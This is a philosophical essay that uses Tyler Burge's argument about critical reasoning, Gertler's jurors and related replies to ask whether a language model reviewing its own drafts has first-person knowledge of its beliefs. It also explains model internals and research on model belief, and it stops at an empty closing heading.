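# Critical reasoning, self-knowledge and AI self-critique

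## Attitudes, critical reasoning and how a language model reviews its own text

Critical reasoning, as the American philosopher Tyler Burge uses the term, means assessing reasons as reasons and letting the assessment guide what one thinks. People do it when they catch their own mistakes. For example, a woman might work out that her last train leaves at 23:40, notice that she read the Sunday timetable on a Friday, then drop the conclusion and look again. Large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how it will continue, now write corrections that look much the same. A model with both timetables in its input may answer 23:40, add that this train runs only on Sundays, and give the Friday time instead.

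Burge argued in 1996 that nobody can do what the woman does without first-person knowledge of the belief under review and the reasons for it. It is less clear whether the model has such knowledge of its own conclusion or evaluates a line of text as any other reader would, and the corrected answer looks the same either way.

### Beliefs and judgements about beliefs

An attitude is a mental state with a content, such as a belief or an intention to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) distinguishes the kind of attitude from the proposition it concerns, so one person can believe a proposition that another doubts or merely hopes is true. Most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs, which persist while the person thinks about something else. A standing belief becomes occurrent when it comes to mind.

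"The train leaves at 23:40" expresses a first-order judgement because it concerns the world. "I believe it leaves at 23:40, but only because I misread the timetable" expresses a second-order judgement because it concerns an attitude. Reasoning moves from some attitudes to others on the strength of reasons, and it can do so without any second-order judgements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge thinks that some animals probably have reasons for their perceptual beliefs although they cannot understand those reasons at all. Critical reasoning also requires understanding the reasons. Sorgiovanni (2019), in *The Agential Point of View*, quotes Burge's description of it as reasoning "guided by an appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such". A traveller who notices that she misread the timetable but still sets out for the 23:40 has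 assessed her reasons without being guided by that assessment.

First-person knowledge is the knowledge a thinker has of its own attitudes in a way open to nobody else. Not everything a person knows about their own mind is of this kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, but he is wrong. Had he been right, she would have learned something true about herself, but anyone else could have learned it by asking him. Third-person evaluation assesses a belief, argument or text on grounds that any outside observer could use, so it does not depend on whose conclusion is being assessed. This need not make it worse criticism. A friend reading someone's notes could find a mistake in them, and might find it sooner than the writer does.

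Philosophers disagree about how first-person knowledge works, and a minority doubts that it is special. Gilbert Ryle (1949) thought that we learn about our own minds much as we learn about other people's, by "eavesdropping" on what we say aloud and silently. Psychological research gives this view some support. The same encyclopedia entry describes work by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which subjects said they preferred one product for its quality, although the products were identical and the choice in fact depended on their position. Wilson later limited this conclusion to unconscious causes and accepted that people have privileged access to conscious ones. Still, people often guess at their own reasons as an observer would, so a comparison with models should not assume that humans always know why they act.

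### What happens when a model rereads its text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called its context, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps, and the input at each step includes everything the model has written so far.

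*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a language model carries more than text from one step to the next. For each token, the model computes activations, long lists of numbers that it updates layer by layer using its weights, the numbers set by training. In every layer it also stores a key, which indexes the information at that position, and a value, which holds the information. At a later token, the model forms a query, compares it with the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than today's largest, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to the 100 earlier tokens, with eight sets of keys and values per token in each of 80 layers. Each link carries 128 numbers.

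These links run only backwards, so when the model writes "That is wrong, the 23:40 runs on Sundays", the activations over its first answer don't change. The wrong answer also stays in the context, where it can affect what comes next. A person who gives up a belief no longer has it, but when a model retracts an answer, only its later output shows whether it has given that answer up.

A chat system formats a conversation as one sequence of turns, each starting with a marker that labels it as the user's or the assistant's. Developers train the model on many conversations in this format, so the label affects how the model treats the text that follows. The label is also the only explicit sign of who wrote that text. Whoever controls the software can put their own words into the assistant's turn, a technique called prefill, and the model continues as if it had written them. Many recent models also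 write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text before the final answer. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output, and some systems delete it once the answer is complete.

Self-critique is a model's evaluation of its own text to decide whether to keep or revise it. It can happen at several points, and the information available to the model differs between them. Review by a different model is a useful comparison but does not count as self-critique.

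| Where the review happens | Text in the context | Activations over the reviewed text | Usual label on that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the reasoning trace | The question and every step so far | The original ones | Assistant |
| Later in the same turn | The question, the draft and any trace | The original ones | Assistant |
| In a later turn | The conversation, sometimes without the trace | The original ones or a close copy, if the trace is still there | Assistant |
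| In a fresh session | The draft and a new instruction | New ones, from the same weights | User |
| By another model | Whatever text it receives | New ones, from different weights | User, or assistant if it takes over the conversation |

The third row needs some explanation. Servers often discard the stored keys and values between turns, and the model then recomputes them from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the same model, given the same transcript, produces almost identical values, with only tiny rounding differences. If the system has deleted the reasoning trace, the recomputation starts from different text, and the model rereads its answer without the steps that led to it. A fresh session changes more, because the draft now follows an instruction such as "find the errors in this essay". Every position draws on everything before it, so the activations over the draft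 differ from its first word on.

When another model takes over, it has to build its own activations from scratch. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate the loss with a couplet. Asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found that an internal feature for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have the words but not the plan, and might well end the line on "habit". Similarly, an outside reviewer can check whether the steps of a finished argument hold, but it has no access to anything the first model computed and did not write down.

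### What there is to review

The woman reviews a belief, and the most obvious counterpart in the model's case is the sentence on the page. The sentence has a content, and the model can assess and replace it. But a sentence is not an attitude, since a novelist can write one without believing it. If there is nothing more to review than the sentence, then every review of it is third-person evaluation, because anyone who can read the page has access to everything under review.

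An internal state led the model to write the sentence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) recounts earlier work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that language models represent truth as a roughly linear direction in their activations, and by Li and colleagues, who made models more truthful by pushing the activations along that direction. Such a state is at least a plausible candidate for a belief, since it affects what the model writes and the writing can fail to match it. However, Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 result from Lampinen and colleagues that the direction tracks what the model's current persona, the character it is adopting, treats as true. The same weights might then hold different beliefs in different roles.

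The attitude might also be a standing disposition to answer, bet and decide in a certain way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models have dispositions consistent enough to count as beliefs. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they gave each model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the rest. The predictions put the remaining answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

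Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A model's belief about a case therefore lies partly in its weights and partly in the text it has produced in that run, so a model that reviews its draft in a fresh session may not have the belief that shaped the draft.

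A model's present answer also doesn't show how the model will respond to new evidence, which review is supposed to bring to bear. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the content of a belief from its weight, the amount of evidence needed to shift it. In its experiments, the model received a rate as a plain statement and then answered two questions about it that an ideal reasoner would have answered alike. Under one question, no further evidence moved the model's belief. Under the other, the stated rate carried as much weight as 54 observations. It is hard to describe such uneven dispositions as one belief that the model could know it has or revise as a whole.

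It is also disputed who the believer would be. The philosopher David Chalmers favours the thread, meaning the whole conversation, even if several models take part in it. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, one model as it runs in one conversation, and think the definition may need to include a persona. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these because he thinks successive processing steps are too weakly connected for any lasting subject to span them. The choice changes what counts as reviewing one's own reasoning. If a second model takes over a conversation and corrects the first, Chalmers would count the two as the same thinker, but Beckmann and Butlin would not. On their view, even the same model is reviewing another thinker's work if it reviews the text in a new session. On Birch's view, no text is ever reviewed by its own author. The best reply to him is that processing steps are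 linked in the ways Beckmann and Butlin describe.

### Whether a model believes anything

A sceptic will say that none of these candidates is a belief about trains. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models had would be about statistical correlations between tokens.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) begin with a related worry in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but ask whether any of them are beliefs. On their account, a belief is distinguished by having truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if it is false, whereas someone who believes it does. The standard for the states of a model that has only learned to continue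 text is how well they help to predict the data. Even a false internal model of the world would do its job if it made prediction easier. On this account, a language model trained only to continue text therefore has no beliefs.

Most models that people talk to have had further training, in which human raters reward answers for being truthful, among other things. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this can make truth part of what the models' internal states are for, and so turn those states into beliefs. They acknowledge the objection that raters reward what they take to be true rather than what is true, but leave it unresolved, noting that human perception raises a similar puzzle.

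If such a model has beliefs, they continue, it ought to keep them consistent. To apply this to degrees of belief they need a measure, and they take it from the model's own probabilities after the question "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

A model that gives 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions has a credence of 0.75. Coherence matters because incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be. If a model has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not, the sum of squared distances from the truth is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce it to 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that this holds for incoherent credences in general.

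Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this to norms for changing beliefs over time. Those norms require evidence, which Hofweber and colleagues tie to perception and to learning from others, and they could not say what would count as evidence for a language model. This part of their position bears most on self-critique, because a review is an attempt to change a belief for a reason. It also looks like the most outdated part. A model that runs a program and reads the error message in its context has something that works much like evidence. Smolin and Wilder's estimates also changed with the reasoning that preceded them, though this does not show that they changed for good reasons.

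Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a middle position, modest inflationism, on which we can ascribe mental states to language models, as we already do to animals, without supposing that those states are just like ours. It seems reasonable to ascribe beliefs in this sense to models that critique their own text. A belief here is a state or disposition with a content, which shapes what the model writes and which reasons can change. This assumes nothing about whether models are conscious. A sceptic would say that a model has no beliefs to know in the first person. If we do ascribe beliefs to models, we can suppose that the model that wrote 23:40 also had a belief about the train, and ask whether its correction was about that belief or about the sentence it wrote.

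## A belief that someone is guilty: Burge's argument

Burge set out his argument in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), a paper about human thinkers to which the philosopher Christopher Peacocke replied the same year. In one example, someone concludes that their belief in another person's guilt rests entirely on unreasonable premises or bad reasoning. Burge holds that, normally, it immediately follows that it is reasonable for them to give up the belief or look for new grounds. Few people would disagree with that. More controversially, he claims that this step can be immediate only if people know their own beliefs in a different way from how they know other people's.

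Suppose Martin believes that his colleague Ruth stole £200 from the office cash box. She was the last to leave on Tuesday, and on Wednesday morning the money was gone. Martin then finds his record of Monday's count, which shows that the box was already £200 short. Ruth may still be the thief, but Martin no longer has grounds for thinking so. When he assesses his belief, he does so from what Burge calls the reviewing perspective, while the belief itself belongs to the reviewed perspective. Here both perspectives are Martin's. If his manager Helen assessed the same belief, the reviewing perspective would be hers and the reviewed perspective would still be his.

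### From reviewing a belief to knowing it

Burge's argument is transcendental, meaning that it reasons from something people plainly do back to what must be true for them to be able to do it. He starts from the premise that critical reasoning "does occur among us", which Nick Byrd quotes in the blog post *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*. The first part of the argument is roughly as follows.

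1. Rational norms bind us. For example, our beliefs ought to fit our evidence.
2. We can satisfy some of these norms only by reviewing our own attitudes and our reasons for them.
3. A review makes our reasoning more reasonable only if we have warrant for our judgements about what those attitudes and reasons are.
4. Reviews do make our reasoning more reasonable.
5. So we have warrant for those judgements.

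The argument depends mostly on the third step. If Martin had no right to think that he believes Ruth guilty, or that his belief depends on what happened on Tuesday, he could still correctly work out that Monday's shortfall undermines any case based on Tuesday. But he would have no reason to connect that result with anything he believes, so working it out would not make his beliefs more reasonable. Burge argues that the whole process of reviewing beliefs can be reasonable only if the judgments about what one believes, and why, are reasonable too.

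Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* reconstructs the argument slightly differently, using the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. If we are obliged to check our beliefs against our evidence, we must be able to know what we believe. A sceptic could reply that a person who could not know their own beliefs might have no such obligation. The fourth step blocks that reply. Burge takes it as a fact that people review their beliefs and reason better as a result, and anyone who weighs up his argument and rejects it seems to be reviewing their beliefs too.

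The five steps show that these judgements have some warrant, but not where it comes from. Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, notes that a reliable mental mechanism could supply it, which is not what Burge had in mind. Larkin therefore adds the general principle that we have warrant for any judgement we need in order to operate in accord with the norms of reason. Critical reasoning is one way of operating in accord with those norms, and it needs judgements about our own attitudes, so those judgements are warranted because of their role in it. Peacocke asked whether this gets the explanation backwards, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Burge later held that the role in critical reasoning is only part of the explanation.

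Burge calls this kind of warrant an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with justification, which is warrant that consists in having reasons. A small child who sees a cup on the table is entitled to believe that it is there, even though she cannot argue that her eyesight is reliable and may not have the concept of evidence. Her entitlement depends on facts she knows nothing about, such as the proper working of her visual system and its reliability in the kind of environment that shaped it. Burge thinks people are also entitled to rely on memory, reasoning and what others tell them. Reliability is necessary in every case, but he denies that it is ever enough on its own.

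In the same way, Martin doesn't need evidence that he believes Ruth guilty, nor an explanation of why he may trust his own judgement that he does. He is entitled to the judgement because he makes it in the proper course of reviewing his reasons. Some self-knowledge needs no such argument, because the thought makes itself true, as when a person thinks "I am now thinking that water is wet". But Martin might say to himself "I believe Ruth did it" after his suspicion had faded, and he would be wrong. Burge wrote the 1996 paper partly to explain our right to judgements like this, which thinking alone cannot make true.

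### Why observation would not be enough

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong could have accepted all of this. Gertler points out that he described self-knowledge as the product of a self-scanning process in the brain and agreed that purposeful thinking requires it. On his view, Martin learns about his beliefs through a kind of inner perception, much as he learns about the cash box by looking. Burge's first conclusion is only that we have warrant, which is compatible with Armstrong's view. To rule that view out, Burge needed a further argument about the kind of warrant that critical reasoning requires.

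Burge argues against the view that all self-knowledge is observational. On this view, people know their own attitudes by noticing or remembering sensations and inner events and reasoning about them, or by watching their own behaviour and hearing about it from others. Burge accepts that people learn some things about themselves in these ways, but argues that they could not reason critically if they learned about their attitudes only in these ways.

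Helen's case shows why. She hears Martin accuse Ruth, knows about Monday's count and concludes that he ought to drop his belief. Suppose Martin also saw Ruth take the money on the previous Sunday and has told nobody. Helen has been careful and her verdict is reasonable, but Martin has no reason to give up his belief, because she is wrong about his grounds for it. If she had been right, her verdict would have fitted his belief, but only because his grounds were what she thought they were, which her reasoning did not guarantee. Sorgiovanni points out that the connection between such a verdict and the other person's belief is therefore neither immediate nor necessary.

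Burge thinks that Martin's own verdict must be connected to his belief in a way that Helen's is not. The second part of the argument continues from the fifth step:

6. In critical reasoning, a reasonable verdict on one's own attitude gives one, immediately, a reason within the reviewed perspective to keep or change that attitude.
7. If people knew their attitudes only by observation, they could be reasonable and still be mistaken about what those attitudes are.
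8. A reasonable verdict would then give them such a reason only if they happened to be right about the attitude.
9. So critical reasoning requires knowledge of one's own attitudes that does not rest only on observation.

Suppose Martin knew his own mind only the way Helen knows it. He notices that he avoids Ruth at lunch and locks his drawer when she is near, and infers that he thinks she is a thief. In fact he avoids her because he forgot her birthday, and he locks the drawer out of habit. He could reasonably conclude that he has this belief, and reasonably condemn it, even though he has no such belief to give up. Burge allows that people sometimes relate to their own attitudes like this. But he calls it nonsense to suppose that they relate to all their attitudes this way, because the attitudes would then be mere objects of inquiry, like the cash box.

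The sixth step is the most questionable, because it isn't obvious that critical reasoning, as Burge defines it, requires such an immediate connection. Helen seems to reason critically about Martin, and Sorgiovanni notes that a man who learned from his own behaviour that he held a grudge could then assess it sensibly.

In reply to the first of these examples, Burge argues that critical reasoning must also be applied to itself. Helen relies on commitments such as the assumption that a shortfall on Monday is evidence against a theft on Tuesday. If she were not inclined to question them, she would be holding Martin to standards that she did not apply to herself, and Burge would not count her as a critical reasoner. This shows that a critical reasoner must be ready to review her own commitments, but not yet that she must know them other than by observation.

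Sorgiovanni answers by reading the sixth step as a norm rather than a condition that all critical reasoning must meet. Roughly, if you reasonably judge that it is reasonable for you to believe something, you ought to believe it. No such norm applies between people, since Helen's judgement about what is reasonable for Martin does not settle what Martin ought to believe. The way we ordinarily criticise people supports this reading. If someone concludes that one of their beliefs is unreasonable but keeps it and cannot say why, we call them unreasonable for that alone.

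According to Sorgiovanni, the norm applies only when the reviewing and reviewed perspectives belong to a single point of view. If Martin's judgements about what he believes could be both reasonable and false, his relation to his own belief would be much the same as Helen's. This makes good sense of Burge's claim that the connection is constitutive of critical reasoning, that is, part of what critical reasoning is. But the claim depends heavily on the word "constitutive", and Begby, in *Cognition through Understanding*, complains that Burge never explains it. Someone who thinks that the man with the grudge is reasoning critically in the full sense will not accept the sixth step just because Burge asserts it. Gertler instead argues that a verdict can act directly on a belief that its owner knows only by observation.

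### Mistakes that are nobody's fault

Burge calls a reasonable mistake of this kind a brute error, meaning a mistaken judgement that involves no malfunction or failure of reason in the person who makes it. In Begby's example, a person sees an apple in a cleverly placed mirror and judges that it is in front of them, when it is behind them. Their eyes are working well and they have drawn the natural conclusion. If someone had warned them about the mirror and they had forgotten, the mistake would be careless and so not a brute error.

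Carelessness or bad reasoning takes away a belief's warrant, but brute error doesn't, so the person in front of the mirror has a warranted but false belief. According to Burge, perception is open to brute errors because the nature of physical objects doesn't depend on how we perceive them, and unlucky circumstances can mislead even a perfect observer.

Burge thinks this kind of self-knowledge is different. Martin could be wrong about whether he believes Ruth guilty. He might tell himself that he has no opinion about her, because he likes to think he is fair-minded, while his suspicion shows in everything he says. But that would be self-deception, a failure in Martin himself, and he would lose his entitlement to the judgement. Bad luck like the mirror could not make him wrong about it while he judged faultlessly. So if he is entitled to the judgement, it is true, although he may think he is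 entitled when he is not.

The reason is easy to see in the simplest cases. Someone who judges "I hereby think that water slakes thirst" thinks the thought about water in the act of reporting it. The report contains the thought it is about, so it cannot occur without that thought, whereas a visual impression of an apple can occur without an apple. A belief that has persisted for weeks is not part of the judgement about it, so Burge had to argue separately that the same protection extends to it. The argument from critical reasoning is meant to show that it must, since otherwise the sixth step would fail.

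Kate, whose therapist wrongly told her that she distrusted her mother, is not a counterexample to Burge's claim, which covers only a person's present, ordinary and accessible attitudes. Her mistake about her own mind was probably a brute error, since she had good reason to trust her therapist. But if she had distrusted her mother, the distrust would have been hidden from her, and she would have had to learn of it from evidence, as she tried to do. The example supports Burge's contrast, because relying on someone else's testimony about her attitude made her mistake possible.

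Burge was less consistent about how strictly self-knowledge is protected from brute error. In 1988 he wrote that such error is impossible wherever people have special authority about themselves, but in 1996 he wrote only that it is severely limited. The weaker claim fits the passage about guilt, where he says that the reason to give up the belief "normally" follows. Sorgiovanni's reading requires the stronger claim, because it assumes that judgements about one's own beliefs cannot be both reasonable and false. If Burge makes only the weaker claim, an opponent could reply that observation might also be right in all but a few unlucky cases. Burge would then have to explain why rare errors undermine the observational account but not his own. Larkin argues that the stronger claim, together with the principle about entitlement, would give us the same privileged warrant for some ordinary beliefs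 about the outside world.

As Sorgiovanni notes, the objection about brute error counts against any account on which a judgement about one's own attitudes could always turn out to be reasonable but false, whether or not the account involves observation. It would apply, for example, to an account on which a brain mechanism reports beliefs without any inner looking, if circumstances could make the mechanism misfire through no fault of the thinker. The argument does not explain how people know their beliefs in the way it requires, and Burge left that question open in 1996.

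### Marking a belief as one's own

In "Reason and the First Person" (1998), Burge argued that a thinker must have the concept "I" to understand reasoning fully. He was defending Descartes, who inferred his own existence from the fact that he was thinking. The eighteenth-century writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg and others objected that the evidence shows only that thinking is going on.

Burge's reply depends on the fact that reasons are reasons to do something. A reason against a belief is a reason to change it, and sometimes this reason must apply without any further premise. Eric Marcus, who quotes the relevant passages in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, recalls Lewis Carroll's dialogue about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts some premises and accepts that they imply a conclusion, but still declines to draw it. Achilles keeps adding premises that the tortoise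 should accept the conclusion, and the tortoise accepts each one without drawing the conclusion. If Martin needed a premise that he should act on his verdict, he would need another that he should act on that premise, and so on without end.

But not every verdict applies in this way. If Martin decides that Helen's belief about the missing money is unreasonable, it does not follow that he should change any of his own beliefs. Someone who fully understands reasoning must therefore be able to mark the attitudes to which a verdict immediately applies, and Burge argues that we do this with "I". An impersonal thinker of Lichtenberg's kind could record that there is a belief in Ruth's guilt and that it rests on a bad premise. The record would be equally true if the belief were Helen's, so nobody could tell from it whose belief needs to change. If Martin thinks "I believe that Ruth is guilty, and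 my belief rests on a bad premise", he identifies the belief as one his verdict gives him reason to change.

The claim is limited to thinkers who fully understand reasoning. Burge thinks that many animals have reasons but cannot mark this distinction. A dog that stops digging for a bone when it sees the bone elsewhere has responded to a reason, but it need not have any idea of a belief as its own. Marcus objects that Burge has the order of explanation backwards. Marcus holds that a thinker can bring beliefs together in reasoning only if it is already conscious of them as its own. By contrast, *Deliberation and the First Person* accepts that reflective control over action requires self-consciousness but denies that control over belief does.

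### Four conditions for a first-person review

The four conditions below are tests for whether a particular review is critical reasoning in Burge's sense. They draw on his two papers, but he offers no such list, and the wording is not his.

| Condition | What it requires | How Martin's review might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The reviewer takes the attitude as its own | He picks apart an old unsigned note accusing Ruth and doesn't realise that he wrote it |
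| Actual reasons | The reviewer assesses the grounds on which it really holds the attitude | He tests the evidence about Tuesday, but suspects Ruth only because of a rumour |
| Directness | The verdict is immediately a reason, within the reviewed perspective, to keep or change the attitude | His verdict bears on his belief only if he has also guessed correctly what he believes |
| Non-observational basis | The reviewer's knowledge of the attitude does not rest only on observed evidence | He infers that he suspects Ruth from the way he avoids her |

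The idea of ownership comes from the 1998 paper. Ownership depends on how the reviewer thinks of the attitude, so having written something is not enough. Martin wrote the note and may still hold the view it expresses, but he criticises it as he would criticise a stranger's. It would not help if he mistook Helen's note for his own. He would then think "I believe this" about a view he may never have held, and if he never held it, his verdict would not apply to any attitude of his.

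The condition of actual reasons follows from the example of guilt, in which the person concludes that their belief *rests on* unreasonable premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that people cannot begin to evaluate their reasons without knowing what they are. If Martin's suspicion comes from a rumour, he can refute the argument about Tuesday without examining the grounds for his belief. This may help him decide whether Ruth is guilty, but he has not reviewed why he thinks she is. People probably fail this condition more often than the others. If Nisbett and Wilson's subjects sincerely believed their own explanations, they would have assessed the wrong reason. Burge claims only that critical reasoners normally know their reasons, which allows for many such failures as long as they are not the norm.

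Directness, the sixth step of the argument, concerns what is reasonable and does not guarantee that the belief changes. Martin might accept that his grounds are worthless and still find himself watching Ruth whenever she goes near the cash box. He would then be unreasonable by his own standards, because his verdict gives him a reason to drop his suspicion. He would not be open to that criticism if only Helen had reached the verdict and she had kept it to herself. A change of mind does not prove that the condition holds either, since his suspicion might fade because he is bored with the subject. Burge also says that people who have to look for some means of making their verdict effective are not, at that point, reasoning critically. This is a stronger demand about how reasons take effect, and directness does not include it.

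The fourth condition is the conclusion of the second part of the argument, and the word "only" in it matters. Martin may have plenty of evidence about his own attitudes, and Helen may remind him of some of it, while he still knows them in the first person. Burge excludes a reviewer who has nothing but such evidence to go on. In his argument this condition follows from directness, but the two are worth separating because different evidence bears on them. Whether a verdict gives someone a reason to change a belief is a question about norms, which we can't settle just by observing that person. How they know about the belief is partly a factual question. An outsider can investigate it by removing or falsifying the evidence that any observer would rely on, then checking whether the reviewer's judgements about its own attitudes are still correct.

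## Two jurors: would observing one's own beliefs be enough?

Gertler agrees with Burge that taking responsibility for a belief differs from merely noticing that one has it, but she denies that the difference lies in how one knows about the belief. She defends empiricism about self-knowledge, the view that judgements about one's own attitudes get their warrant from the same sources as other empirical judgements, such as evidence or a reliable process. If she is right, a thinker could know its beliefs by observation alone and still reason critically, so the fourth condition, a non-observational basis, would be unnecessary.

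### How the jurors differ

Gertler starts from Burge's example of a juror whose belief outlasts his reasons for it, and adds a second juror. Both believe that the defendant is guilty, and each discovers his own belief by a kind of observation. He pictures the defendant, notices that the defendant seems guilty in the picture, and infers that he believes the defendant is guilty. Each juror then reviews the prosecution's case and realises that the evidence is weak.

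The deliberative juror, as Gertler calls her, immediately stops believing that the defendant is guilty. The detached juror accepts that he ought to stop, but notices that he is still strongly inclined to think the defendant did it. So he repeatedly imagines the defendant asleep in bed, where the defendant says he was at the time of the crime, until the belief is gone.

Gertler and Burge agree that only the deliberative juror is reasoning critically. As Gertler reads him, Burge thinks the detached juror fails to do so because he knows his belief only as an observer. But in Gertler's version of the case, the deliberative juror also knows her belief only as an observer, and she still reasons critically.

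Gertler explains the difference by comparing the jurors with Sebastian Gallegos, a Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan. His prosthetic arm responds to nerve signals, so to bend the elbow he has to think about contracting a muscle that is no longer there. She imagines an officer entering the room. Before his injury, Gallegos would simply have saluted. While he is learning to use the arm, he has the same reason to salute, but he must first think about how to make the arm go up. With enough practice, he could salute directly again.

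Gertler says that someone occupies the agential position on doing something, relative to certain reasons, when she can do it directly on the basis of those reasons. "Directly" means without first turning to a separate task meant to bring it about. The deliberative juror occupies the agential position on giving up her belief, relative to the weakness of the evidence. The detached juror does not, because he has to use his imagination to give up his belief, as Gallegos has to use his phantom biceps. On this account, reasoning critically about one's own attitudes means keeping or revising them directly for appropriate reasons. A woman who has trained herself to accept comforting thoughts and reject upsetting ones may do so directly, but her reasons are not appropriate, because the comfort a thought brings is not evidence that it is true.

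Gertler concludes that what matters is how a thinker's reasons affect the attitude, however the thinker knows about it. She can also explain why the deliberative juror is better placed to know her own mind afterwards. Because this juror's beliefs follow her evidence, she can safely infer from the weakness of the evidence that she no longer believes the defendant is guilty. The detached juror would go wrong if he made the same inference. Gertler claims only to have shown that Burge's argument does not rule out empiricism, not to have refuted him.

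### Sorgiovanni's reply

Sorgiovanni answers that the connection Gertler describes is not the one Burge had in mind. When the deliberative juror's verdict removes her belief, it immediately causes the change, but Burge requires that the verdict immediately give her a reason to change the belief. If observation has misled her about what she believes or why, the verdict may give her no such reason.

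Suppose she thinks her belief rests on the testimony of a witness who has turned out to be a liar. It actually rests on a fingerprint that an expert described on the first day, which she has not thought about since. She reasonably judges the belief unfounded, and it disappears at once. Her judgment took effect directly, in Gertler's sense, but she has lost a belief that she had good grounds for all along.

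Because Gertler accepts that the link between verdict and belief is contingent, she could reply that this juror failed to fit her beliefs to her evidence, so her review was not successful critical reasoning. She could add that such failures are compatible with success in most cases. Sorgiovanni requires more than success in most cases, because his reading of Burge leaves no room for reasonable but false judgements about one's own beliefs.

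Sorgiovanni therefore needs an account of self-knowledge on which such errors cannot happen, and he takes one from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. On Boyle's view, believing something and knowing that one believes it are normally two aspects of one state. The juror is aware of her belief simply in finding it credible that the defendant is guilty. When she says "I believe he is guilty", she puts that awareness into words, so she does not need to look at the belief from outside. She might still misremember or be careless. But Sorgiovanni follows Burge in holding that her entitlement depends on her memory and understanding working properly, so a mistake of this kind would remove the entitlement and make her judgement unreasonable as well as false.

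The guarantee holds partly because of how this view counts errors. A juror whose memory slips through no carelessness has done everything she could, and she would be surprised to hear that her judgement was not reasonable. An empiricist may ask why we should not say the same when inner observation goes wrong. Presumably Sorgiovanni would answer that observation can mislead even when it is working well, as in the case of the cleverly placed mirror. That seems right about eyesight, but whether it is also true of the way people learn about their own beliefs depends on how that mechanism works.

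Sorgiovanni is right that Gertler's agential position is not the condition of directness. Directness concerns what a verdict gives someone reason to do, while the agential position concerns what happens when they reach it. But her example still shows, despite his reply, that we cannot tell from a prompt change of mind how the reviewer knew about the belief. The jurors know their beliefs in the same way, but only one changes her mind promptly.

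A footnote in Gertler's paper complicates her conclusion. Suppose someone offers you $100 to raise your most freckled limb. That limb is your left arm, which you can raise at will, but you think it is your right. You then can't directly raise your most freckled limb for the $100. So whether someone occupies the agential position depends on how they think of what they are doing. The same should hold for beliefs. The juror can drop her belief in the defendant's guilt, but she may be unable to drop "the belief I formed on the first day" if she is wrong about which one that was. How reasons affect an attitude therefore depends to some extent on how the thinker identifies it, so the two questions are less separate than Gertler suggests.

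### Peacocke's question of order

The dispute so far is about what kind of warrant people have for judgements about their own attitudes. Peacocke asks where this warrant comes from. He worries that Burge has the explanation backwards, and that these judgements may be able to serve critical reasoning only because we are already entitled to them.

A navigator in fog needs a compass she can trust, but her need doesn't make the needle point north. If the compass is reliable, its magnet explains why, and also why she can steer by it. Likewise, it may be true that nobody could review their beliefs without trustworthy judgements about them, but this doesn't seem to explain what makes those judgements trustworthy.

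Peacocke's alternative is that someone who thinks "I believe that the defendant is guilty" reuses the concepts that make up the belief, so they can hardly get its content wrong. Burge also drew on this idea in 1998, and Sorgiovanni's account of reflection relies on a later version of it. But the juror might be right about the content and wrong about the attitude, if she only suspects that the defendant is guilty. She also does not learn what her grounds are by reusing the concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* lists other accounts, which explain the warrant by the perfect reliability of some self-ascriptions or by the thinker's direct access to the states concerned.

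The best defence of Burge is probably that his argument gives us reason to think we have the entitlement, but doesn't fully explain what it consists in. A navigator who always reaches port can infer that her compass works before she knows anything about magnets. This fits Burge's later view that the role in critical reasoning is only part of the explanation. But if the explanation lies partly elsewhere, an empiricist can offer a reliable mechanism as the missing part, and Burge then has to rely on the argument about brute error to rule it out.

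### From "p" to "I believe that p"

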